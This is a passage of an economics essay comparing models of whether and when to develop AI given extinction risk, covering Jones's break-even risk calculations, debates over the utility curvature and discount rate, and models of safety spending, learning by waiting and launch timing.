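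The evidence from people's choices about work seems closer to what Jones needs, because γ in his model measures how much better life gets as consumption rises. A worker who turns down overtime is judging how much extra consumption would improve their life, while an investor who avoids shares may simply hate losing money. But Chetty concludes from the conflict between the two kinds of evidence that the standard theory, in which one curve explains every choice about risk, fails in many settings. Jones's model applies one such curve to a very large gamble, the decision whether to proceed with AI.

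A third source of evidence on γ is how the value of life changes with income. In Jones's formula, a 1% rise in consumption raises the dollar value of a year of life by γ + 1/v per cent. At v = 6, this is about 1.2% for log utility and 2.2% for γ = 2. Trammell and Jones cite estimates of this increase between 0.7% and 1.5%. Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, used surveys from many countries and found about 0.55% in richer countries and 1% in poorer ones. Even the highest of these estimates, 1.5%, would imply a γ of only about 1.3.

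These figures also cast doubt on the conclusion about rich and poor. The stopping rule depends on the value of life relative to consumption. If the dollar value of life rises by only 0.55% when consumption rises by 1%, that ratio falls as people get richer, and rich people should accept more risk than poor people. This is so even though life is worth more dollars in rich countries. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) estimates an average of $6.4 million per life in rich countries and $107,000 in low-income countries.

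These results don't support gambling on AI. At Chetty's higher average of 0.97, with δ = 1%, the planner should run the AI for 53 years and accept a 41% chance of extinction. At 0.71, the planner should never stop, even though extinction eventually becomes certain, because utility grows faster than the chance of survival shrinks. Hardly anyone would accept that advice. The estimates come from people whose pay changed by ordinary amounts, so they are weak evidence about the value of being 55 times richer, let alone a million times.

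Jones prefers a γ above 1, partly because he dislikes the implication that log utility would justify almost any risk in exchange for unlimited wealth. His objection is reasonable at extreme levels of wealth. But it means he is choosing γ partly for the answer it gives, so the model can't be independent evidence for caution.

### New kinds of goods

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) argues for a high γ on the intuition that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television or a third iPhone. This is convincing for more of the same goods, but the television was once a new kind of good, and AI might invent many other new kinds.

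The economist Philip Trammell develops this objection in *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, which imagines a society whose only consumer good is horses. Its economists would find that extra horses soon stop making people much happier and conclude that welfare has a ceiling. Yet a middle-class person today seems better off than anyone could be with unlimited horses and nothing else. Utility from any fixed set of goods can have a ceiling while new goods keep raising it. A loaf of bread twice the usual size doesn't raise it, because people could already buy two loaves. In the abstract of a paper reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), Trammell argues that standard growth models therefore understate the benefits of growth.

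Trammell's approach could also explain some of the conflicting evidence on γ. People may invest cautiously because they gain little from extra spending on today's goods, yet still save for a richer future because there will be better things to buy.

In Jones's model with γ = 2 and δ = 1%, if new goods raise the ceiling on utility by 0.5% for each year the AI runs, the best period of use rises from 4.5 years to 11, and the accepted risk rises from 4% to about 10%. If the ceiling rises by 1% a year or more, the planner should never stop, as when γ is 0.71. Bounded utility therefore supports caution only if the ceiling stays roughly fixed.

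Jones has since taken up the idea with Trammell. They estimate how much better American lives have become from the growth in the value of a statistical life, the interest rate and the rate of pure time preference. The value of a life in dollars is lifetime utility divided by the value of an extra dollar, and interest rates indicate how fast the value of an extra dollar is falling. Their preliminary results show that lifetime utility has risen five- to sevenfold since 1940, whereas a standard bounded utility curve with 2% growth gives only a doubling. They suggest that new and better goods have raised the upper bound on utility.

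The estimate is fragile because an error of one percentage point in any of the three numbers changes the yearly growth of welfare by one point. In the version that gives a sevenfold rise, lifetime utility fell by 0.5% a year between 1980 and 2024, when home computers, the internet and smartphones arrived. If those inventions didn't raise the ceiling, it isn't obvious that AI's would.

Even if the larger estimates are right, they describe progress without advanced AI. If the ceiling rises anyway, the future is more valuable and extinction is a greater loss, so the rise is not in itself a reason to hurry. The case for proceeding depends on how much faster AI would bring new goods. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth* rejects the whole exercise because we cannot use today's link between wealth and welfare to work out what life after a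 superintelligence would be worth. That may be true, but then people who favour speed have no estimate either.

The most persuasive example of a new good in Trammell and Jones's work is a life-extending medical treatment. Nathan Rothschild had enormous wealth but died of an infection in 1836, when no quantity of the goods on sale could have saved him.

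## Jones's second model: lower death rates and the discount rate

Jones's second model lets AI lower the death rate as well as make people richer. Jones thinks that an AI capable of producing 10% growth might also cure cancer and heart disease. In this model, society either adopts AI permanently or never does, whereas in the first model a planner decided how long to run it. If society adopts AI, it faces the whole risk of extinction at that moment. Without AI, consumption keeps growing at the ordinary rate.

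### The model

Consumption per person grows at a yearly rate g, people die at a rate m, and babies arrive at a rate b per head of population. The planner adds up everyone's welfare and discounts later welfare at ρ. Deaths shrink the population that will enjoy a later year and births enlarge it, so the weight on each person's welfare falls over time at an effective rate of

r = ρ − b + m.

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) derives nearly the same sum for a family that cares about its descendants, but adds a term for the yearly risk of extinction. In its model, births can make up for individual deaths, but nothing can make up for extinction.

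With today's consumption set to 1 and γ above 1, total welfare per person now alive is

U = ū/r − 1/[(γ − 1)(r + (γ − 1)g)].

The first term is the value of the future if everyone enjoyed the maximum welfare, ū, from the start. The second is the loss from not being infinitely rich, which gets smaller as growth speeds up. The break-even risk is 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI), as in the formula for Ana and Ben.

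Jones assumes that without AI, consumption grows 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. He sets ρ − b at 1%, so r is 2%. The death rate is the same at every age, an assumption economists call perpetual youth, so an 80-year-old in the model can expect to live another 100 years.

### Infinite wealth and longer lives

Jones considers an AI that raises growth to 10%, and then a more extreme one that makes consumption infinite at once. He calls the second case a singularity. It is the easier one to work out, because the second term of U disappears. If r₀ and g₀ are the rates without AI and r₁ is the effective discount rate with it, the break-even risk is

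1 − (r₁/r₀) × (1 − w), where w = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × r₀/(r₀ + (γ − 1)g₀).

Here v is the value of a year of life, which Jones again sets at six years of consumption, and w is the break-even risk if AI brings wealth but no extra years of life. The steps below are for γ = 2, where the ceiling on welfare is 7.

- Without AI, U is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325.
- With infinite consumption and the same death rate, U is 7/0.02 = 350. The break-even risk is 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%.
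- If AI also halves the death rate to 0.5%, r falls to 1.5% and U is 7/0.015 = 467. The break-even risk is 1 − 325/467, or 30.4%.

Infinite wealth is worth only a 7.1% risk because welfare today is already 6 out of a possible 7. Wealth can add at most a seventh of the maximum, and ordinary growth would provide half of that gain anyway, after discounting. The remaining half is 7.1% of the maximum. One commenter in *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth* complains that the paper only restates its premise that people who don't care much about enormously wonderful futures won't give up much to reach them. That's a fair description of this result, which depends almost entirely on the ceiling on welfare. New kinds of goods could raise that ceiling.

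The table gives Jones's break-even risks for all his cases. The row for 1.25, the value Freeman and Groom recommend, comes from the same formulas.

| γ | 10% growth, death rate stays at 1% | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate stays at 1% | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 1.25 | 17.3% | 40.0% | 32.0% | 49.0% |
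| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 1 or below, welfare has no upper limit, and infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. When γ is 2 or 3, infinite consumption is hardly better than 10% growth, and the death rate matters far more than either. If AI halved the death rate but did not raise growth, the break-even risk for γ = 2 would still be 25.8%.

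### Why extra years keep their value

Jones explains this by saying that lower mortality and existential risk are "in the same units". From an individual's point of view, a lower chance of dying from cancer can directly offset a higher chance of dying from AI. A person who is already rich gains very little from becoming ten times richer, but an extra year of life adds a full year of welfare, worth almost 7 when γ = 2, and greater wealth makes that year slightly better.

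Even small medical gains can therefore change the answer. Suppose AI brings infinite consumption but reduces the death rate only from 1% to 0.9%. With γ = 2, the break-even risk rises from 7.1% to 11.8%. This increase is larger than the one from replacing 10% growth with infinite consumption.

The offset is even clearer in Jones's first model, where the risk of extinction is also a yearly rate. Houlden supposes that the AI makes the population grow while it runs, perhaps through better medicine. If the population grows 0.5% a year and the extinction risk is 1% a year, the planner should act as if the risk were only 0.5%. If the population's yearly growth rate is higher than the yearly extinction risk, the planner should never switch the AI off, even though running it forever makes extinction certain eventually.

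Jones's break-even risks for longer lives may still be too high. He counts a person's second century at full value, whereas on Bostrom's curve for years of life, added years are worth less than the first ones. Jones also gives no extra weight to everyone dying together.

Jones chose a halved death rate as an example of a large improvement, and the model is not evidence that AI would achieve it. For someone who expects a richer world with roughly today's medicine, the relevant columns are those in which the death rate stays at 1%. In those columns, a planner with γ = 2 refuses any risk above 7.1%.

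### What happens when the future counts for more

The discount rate has a large effect in this model, though it had none in the first. Jones lowers ρ − b from 1% to −0.45%, which could mean a birth rate of 1% and pure time preference of 0.55%. The table shows his results with infinite consumption.

| γ | Death rate stays at 1%: ρ − b = 1% | Death rate stays at 1%: ρ − b = −0.45% | Death rate halved: ρ − b = 1% | Death rate halved: ρ − b = −0.45% |
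|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93.4% | 91.0% | 95.1% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 3.1% | 30.4% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 26.9% | 91.0% |

When AI brings only wealth, giving the future more weight makes the planner more cautious. Ordinary growth would make people more than seven times richer within a century, which with γ = 2 provides 86% of the benefit of infinite wealth. AI would therefore add almost nothing to the lives of people in later centuries, who would never live at all if it caused extinction. The break-even risk approaches zero as the effective discount rate does.

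When AI also saves lives, the result is the opposite. A planner with γ = 2 should accept a 90% chance of killing everyone to cut the yearly death rate by half a percentage point. This is because Jones holds the birth rate per person fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow half a percentage point faster forever. After 1,000 years, it is 148 times as large as it would be without AI. The effective discount rate falls from 0.55% to 0.05%, and about 60% of the value of the future with AI then comes from people alive more than 1,000 years from now.

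Jones gives a second example to answer the objection that no population can grow like this indefinitely. In it, the same number of babies are born every year whatever the death rate, and nobody discounts the future. If AI doubles life expectancy, the population settles at twice its former size. Total welfare also doubles, so the break-even risk is 50%. The planner can therefore accept a large risk even without permanent population growth. But 50% is well below 91%, so permanent growth accounts for much of the result in the table.

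A more serious weakness of both examples is their assumption that, without AI, consumption eventually catches up but medicine never does. If ordinary research also halved the death rate, but 50 years later than AI, the break-even risk would fall from 91% to 22% with γ = 2 and ρ − b at −0.45%. Even that 22% comes almost entirely from the extra people who survive those 50 years and whose descendants go on enlarging the population. In Jones's example with fixed births, the break-even risk would fall from 50% to zero, because AI would only bring longer lives 50 years sooner, while extinction would destroy an unlimited future. Bostrom made the same argument in 2003. A planner who gives great weight to the distant future should accept a large risk for the sake of longer lives only if they cannot be achieved without AI.

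### Counting only people alive now

With the birth rate b set to zero, the same model describes people who care only about those already alive. The discount rate ρ and the birth rate enter the formulas only as ρ − b, so Jones's main case, ρ − b = 1%, also describes someone who ignores future generations and discounts at 1%. The table gives the break-even risks at other rates, with γ = 2 and infinite consumption.

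| Pure time preference | Death rate stays at 1% | Death rate halved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 52.4% |
| 0.5% | 6.1% | 37.4% |
| 1% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3% | 9.5% | 20.8% |
| 33% | 13.5% | 14.8% |

The discount rate again has opposite effects in the two columns, this time without population growth. Someone who doesn't discount their own future would lose more in a catastrophe but also gain more from a second century of life. At a 3% discount rate, most of the extra years are too far away to matter much.

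The case for a large gamble is also harder to undermine in this model, because even if ordinary medicine would achieve the same gains in 50 years, they would come too late for someone who will die in 30.

### When more people stop making the world better

The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, thinks it odd that AI could double lifespans and make everyone infinitely rich without affecting the birth rate. Births might rise substantially, especially if digital minds count as people. With harsimony's settings, the acceptable risk is 30% in Jones's original model and 52% in one where AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The acceptable risk approaches 100% as the growth rate approaches the discount rate, ρ.

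A planner who follows such a rule more than once will probably destroy the world. If society takes a 30% risk at each of five turning points, its chance of surviving all five is 17%. Jones's planner faces the choice once, but AI companies keep releasing new systems, and each might carry some risk.

To make the planner more careful, harsimony lets the value of extra people fall as the population grows. Valuing the population by its logarithm reduces the risk the planner accepts to 36%, and a more sharply curved function reduces it to 8%. By harsimony's count, the median published estimate of the probability of doom was 25%, so a planner who believed that estimate would stop only under the more sharply curved function.

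The logarithmic version gives the present population no value, because it sets that population to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, which is also the value of extinction. The justification for using 1 is that adding a constant to a utility function changes nothing, but the constant does matter when the value of extinction is fixed at zero. The break-even risk therefore depends heavily on the units used for population. With ρ at 3%, γ = 2 and infinite consumption, raising population growth from 1% to 2% gives a break-even risk of 53% if the population starts at 1, and about 10% if it starts at eight billion.

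The 8% figure does start from today's population, which is already so large that adding more people contributes almost nothing. What remains is roughly the value of infinite wealth alone, which Jones puts at 7.1%. This makes sense to someone who doubts that a larger population makes the world better, but much less to someone who would like to live to 200, because harsimony's function counts their second century as just another addition to the population.

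### Should anyone discount for time alone?

Because ρ can change the break-even risk so much, it matters whether a positive ρ is defensible. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, a paper on how much of its income a nation should save, Ramsey (1928) called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. He assumed that wealth could raise the rate of enjoyment only up to a limit, which he named Bliss, so his view of wealth was closer to γ = 2 than to log utility.

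His rule requires the present generation to save a lot. In his illustration, a family with £500 a year should save about £300, which he admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest. He also worked out the case with discounting. In his example, an enjoyment counts twice as much as the same one a century later, which implies a rate of about 0.7% a year, close to the British Treasury's 0.5%.

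Parfit (1981), in *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate*, thinks the £300 is a reason to limit how much one generation must sacrifice for others. Many people would instead take it as a reason to discount, but a discount rate is a poor substitute for such a limit because it also applies when no sacrifice is involved. Suppose we can prevent either a minor catastrophe soon or a major one much later, and either choice would demand the same of us. Under a high enough discount rate, we should prevent the minor one.

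Parfit answers other arguments for discounting in the same way. If later effects are less certain, we should weight them by their probabilities. If later people will be richer, we should give an extra pound less weight because they are rich. Jones's model already does both, through the risk of extinction and through γ, so neither argument can justify a further discount for time.

The argument from opportunity cost is that money invested today grows, so compensating someone for an injury in 20 years costs less now than compensating them for the same injury next year. Parfit replies that this makes the compensation cheaper but doesn't make the injury less bad. The argument fails if nobody is going to pay compensation, and it certainly fails for extinction, which leaves nobody to compensate.

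Parfit is more sympathetic to the idea that people may favour their own children over distant descendants. But he thinks this preference should level off, since it is hard to see why the sixth generation should matter less than the fifth, and he denies that it applies to severe harms. Mogensen is more willing to defend discounting on this basis in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, where delta is the rate of pure time preference. Mogensen suggests that moral philosophers broadly agree on a rate of zero because they have neglected people's reasons to favour those close to them. Even if that is right, these reasons support caring more about the living than about strangers in the far future, but they give the living no reason to discount their own old age.

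The main opposition comes from economists who infer the discount rate from people's behavior. In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2006) argued that the British government's climate review could recommend immediate, drastic cuts in emissions only because it used a discount rate near zero, and that rates matching actual interest rates and savings would not support its conclusions. A government that ignores how its citizens value the future may also be imposing a philosopher's preferences on them. Parfit mentions this democratic argument but sets it aside.

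However, people's behaviour doesn't clearly show which discount rate to use. According to Growiec and Prettner, a meta-analysis of experiments found an average rate of about 33% a year, while economists' models of whole economies typically use about 5%. At 33%, halving the death rate hardly changes the break-even risk for living people, as the last row of the table above shows. Probably nobody would want to use a 33% rate to plan their own life, let alone a country's future.

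Interest rates are a better guide, but to get from them to ρ we need to know γ. Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, surveys the standard method, which uses the Ramsey equation:

interest rate = ρ + γ × growth rate of consumption.

If the interest rate is 5% and consumption grows at 2%, ρ is 3% when γ is 1 and 1% when γ is 2. If γ changes in Jones's model, ρ must therefore change too to stay consistent with the same interest rate. Any impatience that comes from the chance of dying is already in m.

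Ramsey seems to have felt differently about the future in private. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) discusses an after-dinner talk in which he gave the distant future less weight. The economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation is that in the talk Ramsey was describing his personal discount rate, and in the paper the right rate for public decisions. The distinction is sensible, because I may care less about my nineties than about next year without thinking that a government should care less about people born in 2100.

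Houlden describes a version of Jones's model that separates these two rates. If people discount their own lives at 1% a year, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years increases the value of a life from the equivalent of 50 undiscounted years to 67, which justifies a risk of 25%. If the number of births is fixed, the government's rate for later generations does not affect this figure, because every generation gains in the same proportion. The acceptable risk then depends on how much people discount their own lives, and the 91% figure no longer holds.

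So even if Ramsey and Parfit are right about discounting, it doesn't follow that society should be cautious about AI. With a discount rate of zero, the choice depends heavily on whether people could get the longer lives without AI, and we can't learn that from the ethics of discounting.

### The option to wait

Jones compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, so a break-even risk of 30% is not a case against pausing. He acknowledges that it may be best to wait while the risk can still be reduced. In his case with γ = 2, infinite consumption, a halved death rate and ρ − b of 1%, adopting AI now at a 10% risk is much better than never adopting it. But a one-year pause is better still if it cuts the risk to below about 9.5%.

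Houlden examines pauses using Jones's first model, with 30% growth while the AI runs, 2% growth otherwise and an extinction risk of 1% a year. A six-month pause reduces that yearly risk to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause is worthwhile only when γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. In the best case, the pause raises the value of the future by 3.27%, and when it is not worthwhile, it lowers that value by around 0.4%. A high γ counts against the pause, even though it made Jones's planner more cautious, because a planner with a high γ would run the AI only briefly, so a lower yearly risk saves fewer lives.

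Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause, assuming that the yearly risk falls by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. In two cases, the best pauses were 5 and 13 years, which at the 10% rate would reduce the risk to 0.6% and 0.27%. In most of the others, the best choice was not to pause, but those results are unreliable. In August 2025, Houlden reported that the code had been finding the best choice only among nearby options, and that with corrected code a pause is best in some further cases. All these calculations assume that waiting makes AI safer, which Houlden doubts unless people use the time for safety research.

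## Growth, learning and background risk: three models of delay

In Jones's first model, the yearly risk from AI is the same whenever the planner starts, and Houlden had to assume how much safer a pause would make AI. Three other models give a reason for the risk to change. In one, a richer society might spend more on safety. In another, people might find out whether a technology is harmful before they depend on it. In the third, researchers might make AI safer during a delay, while the risks from nuclear weapons and pandemics continue. The models also differ in whether they assume that delay itself is safe, and this assumption matters at least as much as γ or ρ.

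### How growth could pay for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in a 2020 paper that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", with enough technology to destroy itself but too little wealth to spend much on safety. Faster growth, he argued, would raise the risk for a while but improve the chance of surviving in the long run. He later rewrote the model with Philip Trammell. In their version, a catastrophe includes any human-caused extinction or equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, whether or not AI causes it.

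*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a yearly risk that depends only on the level of technology. If technology stops advancing, the yearly risk stays constant, which makes catastrophe certain eventually. Humanity can survive indefinitely only if further progress makes the yearly risk fall towards zero quickly enough. If it does, faster progress reduces the total risk, because people spend fewer years at each dangerous level. A shock that returned the world to 1924 technology might lower the yearly risk, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

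This doesn't explain why the risk should ever fall, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add spending on safety. Let A be the most that society could consume, which grows with technology. People consume a share x of it and give up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning risky kinds of production. The yearly risk is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where δ̄ is a constant, α measures how much technology raises the risk, and β measures how much people lower it by consuming less. Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and x stays the same, the risk doubles. But if people keep their old level of consumption and put all the extra output into safety, x halves and so does the risk.

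How much consumption the planner gives up to reduce risk depends on γ. The planner cuts consumption until the welfare lost from a further 1% cut equals the expected benefit of the lower risk. That loss is proportional to C^(1−γ), where C is consumption, and the benefit is proportional to the yearly risk times the value of the future. When γ is above 1, utility is bounded, so as consumption grows, the value of the future levels off while C^(1−γ) keeps falling. The planner therefore accepts less and less risk. In the long run, the yearly risk falls by 29% with each doubling of consumption if γ is 1.5, and by 50% if γ is 2. When γ is exactly 1, the risk falls too slowly to prevent an eventual catastrophe, and when γ is below 1, it settles at a constant level above zero.

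A high γ made Jones's planner switch the AI off sooner, but here it supports faster growth. In both models, someone with a high γ gains little from becoming even richer. Jones's planner can reduce risk only by giving up growth, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner can spend the extra wealth on safety, and growth makes people willing to do so sooner.

A higher discount rate, ρ, makes the planner value the future less and spend less on protecting it. With γ at 1.5, doubling ρ eventually raises the yearly risk at any given level of technology by about 74%. Faster growth still lowers total risk in this model at any discount rate, so a higher ρ doesn't reverse the case for speed.

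In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, γ is 1.5, and both ρ and growth are 2% a year. The yearly risk is 0.1% today, rises for about 25 years and then slowly declines, which gives humanity a 65% chance of surviving. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would add only 0.7 percentage points to that chance, a gain that a modest improvement in AI safety could easily outweigh.

Some evidence suggests that societies buy more safety as they get richer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points to the rising share of spending that goes to health and the sharp increase in research on alternative energy. Spending specifically on existential risk is much smaller. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate of about $100 million a year in 2020, though they think it misses a lot, including the cost of regulation.

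Their simulation implies that the best amount to spend is zero, both today and for the next 25 years. They recognise that this is unappealing and show that a different risk function would avoid it. The result also conflicts with Shulman and Thornley's calculation that a safety programme costing up to $400 billion would already be worth its price to Americans.

### When faster growth adds to the risk

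The argument fails if safety spending does too little to reduce risk. If β is no larger than α, putting all the gains from growth into safety still doesn't reduce the risk, and catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls towards zero. Aschenbrenner found a similar problem in his 2020 model when risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and returns to research diminish quickly.

It can also fail if growth speeds up dangerous technologies more than protective ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety tools improve with time, however fast other technology advances. The yearly risk t years from now is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)². Humanity has a chance of surviving forever if technology grows in proportion to the square root of 1 + t, but catastrophe is certain if it grows in proportion to the square of 1 + t. AI might resemble this example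 if companies can speed up progress in capabilities by buying more computing power, while safety research mostly needs time.

The danger may also come from introducing new technologies rather than from living with them. Suppose the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). If ζ is 1, as it effectively is in Jones's first model, faster progress concentrates the same total risk in fewer years, and only stopping before the dangerous technologies arrive would reduce that total. If ζ is above 1, introducing several technologies at once is more dangerous than introducing them one after another, so faster progress raises the total risk unless people respond by spending more on safety.

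Once a society is already making the best possible trade-off between consumption and safety, a brief acceleration still lowers the total risk if

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1).

When β is 2, the limit is 5 if γ is 1.5, 3 if γ is 2, and 2 if γ is 3. In this case, a higher γ weakens the argument for speed. People with a high γ find further cuts in consumption very painful, so they add less protection when faster progress makes the world more dangerous.

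The December 2025 revision of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on a business website, quotes the revision's explanation that this rate can be finite because growing too fast may add more risk than it removes. The commentary still dismisses pauses as a way to reduce danger. Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration*, which discusses an earlier version of the paper, suggests that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all.

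Neither conclusion follows from the model. Suppose humanity has to get through a dangerous stage that takes 50 years at today's pace, with a background risk of 0.1% a year. Suppose also that developing the new technologies adds a 10% risk over the whole stage at today's pace, and that this added risk is proportional to the pace. The total risk is then about 15% at both today's pace and half of it, and is lowest at about 70% of today's pace, so people should slow down but not stop. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies, since growth lowers risk in their model partly by hastening strict regulation.

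The assumption of good policy is the hardest to accept. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objects that countries may spend on war and dangerous technology however rich they are, because they fear being conquered. If so, growth doesn't automatically produce safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that the danger depends on market structure and institutions as well as on technology. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that an advanced AI's values might become fixed before people realise that growth is increasing the risk, in which case they might never take the necessary precautions.

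Wealth may also come too late to help with AI. A commenter in the same forum discussion asked why many of Aschenbrenner's graphs cover hundreds of years, when discussions of the danger from AI usually concern the next 20 to 100 years. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan considers a dangerous period of only 18 months, which is too short for people to become rich first. Gan recommends concentrating extra safety work near the start of that period, because knowledge gained early protects people for longer.

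### Waiting in order to learn

A society might also delay because it doesn't yet know how harmful a technology is. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The disasters they have in mind include mass unemployment, cyberattacks and disinformation that damages democracy. These are much less severe than extinction but may be irreversible. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest, for example, that schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after discovering that they harm learning.

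In the model, the new technology will turn out to be harmful with probability μ (mu). If it is harmful, the harm appears at a random time, at a yearly rate λ (lambda). Sectors that use the technology then want to switch back, but each has a probability η (eta) of being unable to. A sector should adopt the new technology when

yearly gain in output > μ × λ × η × loss from being unable to switch back.

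The loss includes all later damage and the output that the old technology would have produced, both discounted at ρ.

Each year without a disaster is evidence that the technology is safe, so μ falls. If μ starts at 20% and λ is 10%, ten years without a disaster reduce μ to about 8%. Gradual adoption is therefore better than switching every sector at once, with sectors where the harm would be mild adopting first and those with more to lose waiting for more evidence. Companies will tend to adopt the technology too fast because they don't bear all the damage they might cause. A government can improve on this by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk of a disaster is low enough.

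Suppose the new technology is already 20% more productive than the old one, but a sector that can't switch back would suffer damage worth twice what it produces. Let η be 50%, ρ be 5% and the old technology's growth be 2%. With μ and λ as before, the sector should wait 12 years if the new technology improves by 3% a year, 14 years if it improves by 4%, and 17 years if it improves by 4.5%.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology means a longer wait because they assume that damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so faster progress makes a mistake more harmful. Faster growth also puts more of the total value into later years. A short delay then gives up only a small part of the benefits, while irreversible damage could ruin almost all of them. Bostrom's 2003 argument for putting safety ahead of speed has the same structure.

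The result depends on damage growing as the technology becomes more capable. In the paper's *Online Appendix*, damage stays constant instead, and faster progress then calls for faster adoption. The published version also requires the damage to be large, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman's 2023 abstract required only that it be proportional to the productivity gains. If a harmful technology still produced more than it destroyed, faster progress would again be a reason to adopt it sooner.

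A higher ρ shortens the wait, because much of the irreversible damage lies in the future. In the example with 4% growth, raising ρ from 5% to 6% cuts the wait from 14 years to 9. The model also requires ρ to exceed the new technology's growth rate, since otherwise the future would be infinitely valuable. For the 10% growth that Jones considers, ρ would have to exceed 10%, more than three times the rate that Bostrom calls medium. This makes the model hard to apply to an AI that causes explosive growth.

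This model has no γ because its planner is risk-neutral and values an extra dollar equally at any income. Including γ would give less weight to gains in output and more to ruinous losses, which would favour waiting. It might also weaken the surprising result about faster growth, because a dollar of damage matters less to people who have become much richer.

The case for waiting also depends on how people learn about the technology's harms. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology, reasoning that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread. If people discover harms mainly by using the technology, waiting teaches them much less. Gan notes that another economist, Joshua Gans, studied this case and found that it generally favours faster adoption.

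Even if people learn a lot by waiting, the model supports slow deployment more than a halt to development. The new technology keeps improving while sectors wait to adopt it, so they lose only the output they could have had in the meantime. Gradual adoption also limits how many sectors a disaster can reach. That helps against disinformation or unemployment, but it would not help if a single AI system in one sector could kill everyone.

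### Launching when other dangers outweigh further safety work

Damon Binder's 2021 model is about a single launch. People can build a superintelligent system at any time, and if it shares their goals, it protects them from all later dangers. If it doesn't, they go extinct. While they wait, they face a yearly background risk h from such things as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. If p(T) is the catastrophe probability for a launch in year T, the chance of a good outcome is

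e^(−hT) × (1 − p(T)).

Waiting another year reduces the chance of surviving until launch by a proportion h, but it also gives researchers time to reduce p. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

yearly fall in p / (1 − p) > h,

and people should launch when the two sides are equal. If safety work reduces p at a constant proportional rate s, this happens when p has fallen to h/(h + s).

In Binder's example, the background risk is 0.1% a year and the AI risk falls by 10% a year, so people should launch when the AI risk reaches about 1%. If the AI risk starts at 10%, they should wait about 23 years. The chance of success is 90% with an immediate launch, 95.4% after a ten-year wait, 96.7% after 23 years and 95.1% after 50. In this example, launching immediately is far worse than waiting about 27 years too long.

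The answer is very sensitive to both the background risk and the rate at which safety work reduces the AI risk. If the background risk is 1% a year, people should launch when the AI risk falls to 9%, so they should wait only about a year. The threshold is also 9% if the background risk is 0.1% a year but safety work reduces the AI risk by only 1% a year. If waiting doesn't make AI safer, any background risk is a reason to launch immediately, no matter how dangerous the AI is.

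A government that fears defeat in a nuclear war may use a much higher h than humanity as a whole should. Binder worries that publishing a safety technique could therefore backfire, if it made AI safe enough for that government to launch but not safe enough for everyone else. This is a problem only if the government would otherwise have waited longer for a much safer system. Individuals have a similar reason to hurry, because they may die of ordinary causes before the launch. Bostrom builds his 2026 model around that risk.

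Binder counts only the chance of a good outcome, so γ and ρ don't appear. They do matter if we also count how well people live before and after the launch. Suppose success makes everyone 100 times richer for good and ends the background risk, while consumption would otherwise stay the same. If a year of life is worth u₀ before the launch and u₁ after it, people should launch when the AI risk falls to

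(h + ρ × (1 − u₀/u₁)) / (h + s + ρ).

The table uses this formula with Jones's utility curves and Binder's rates, starting from an AI risk of 10%.

| Pure time preference | Risk at launch, log utility | Wait | Risk at launch, γ = 2 | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 23 years | 1.0% | 23 years |
| 0.5% | 3.0% | 12 years | 1.6% | 18 years |
| 3% | 10.7% | none | 4.0% | 9 years |

A higher ρ favours an earlier launch because people are less willing to wait for the benefits. A higher γ favours a later launch because becoming 100 times richer adds less to their welfare. When ρ is zero, γ makes no difference, because a delay of a few years is negligible compared with an endless future.

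### Is it safe to stand still?

The three models give very different results for a ten-year halt. The table uses the risks from the examples above.

| Model | Danger during the ten years | What people gain by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | About a 1% chance of catastrophe | Nothing, because they get no richer |
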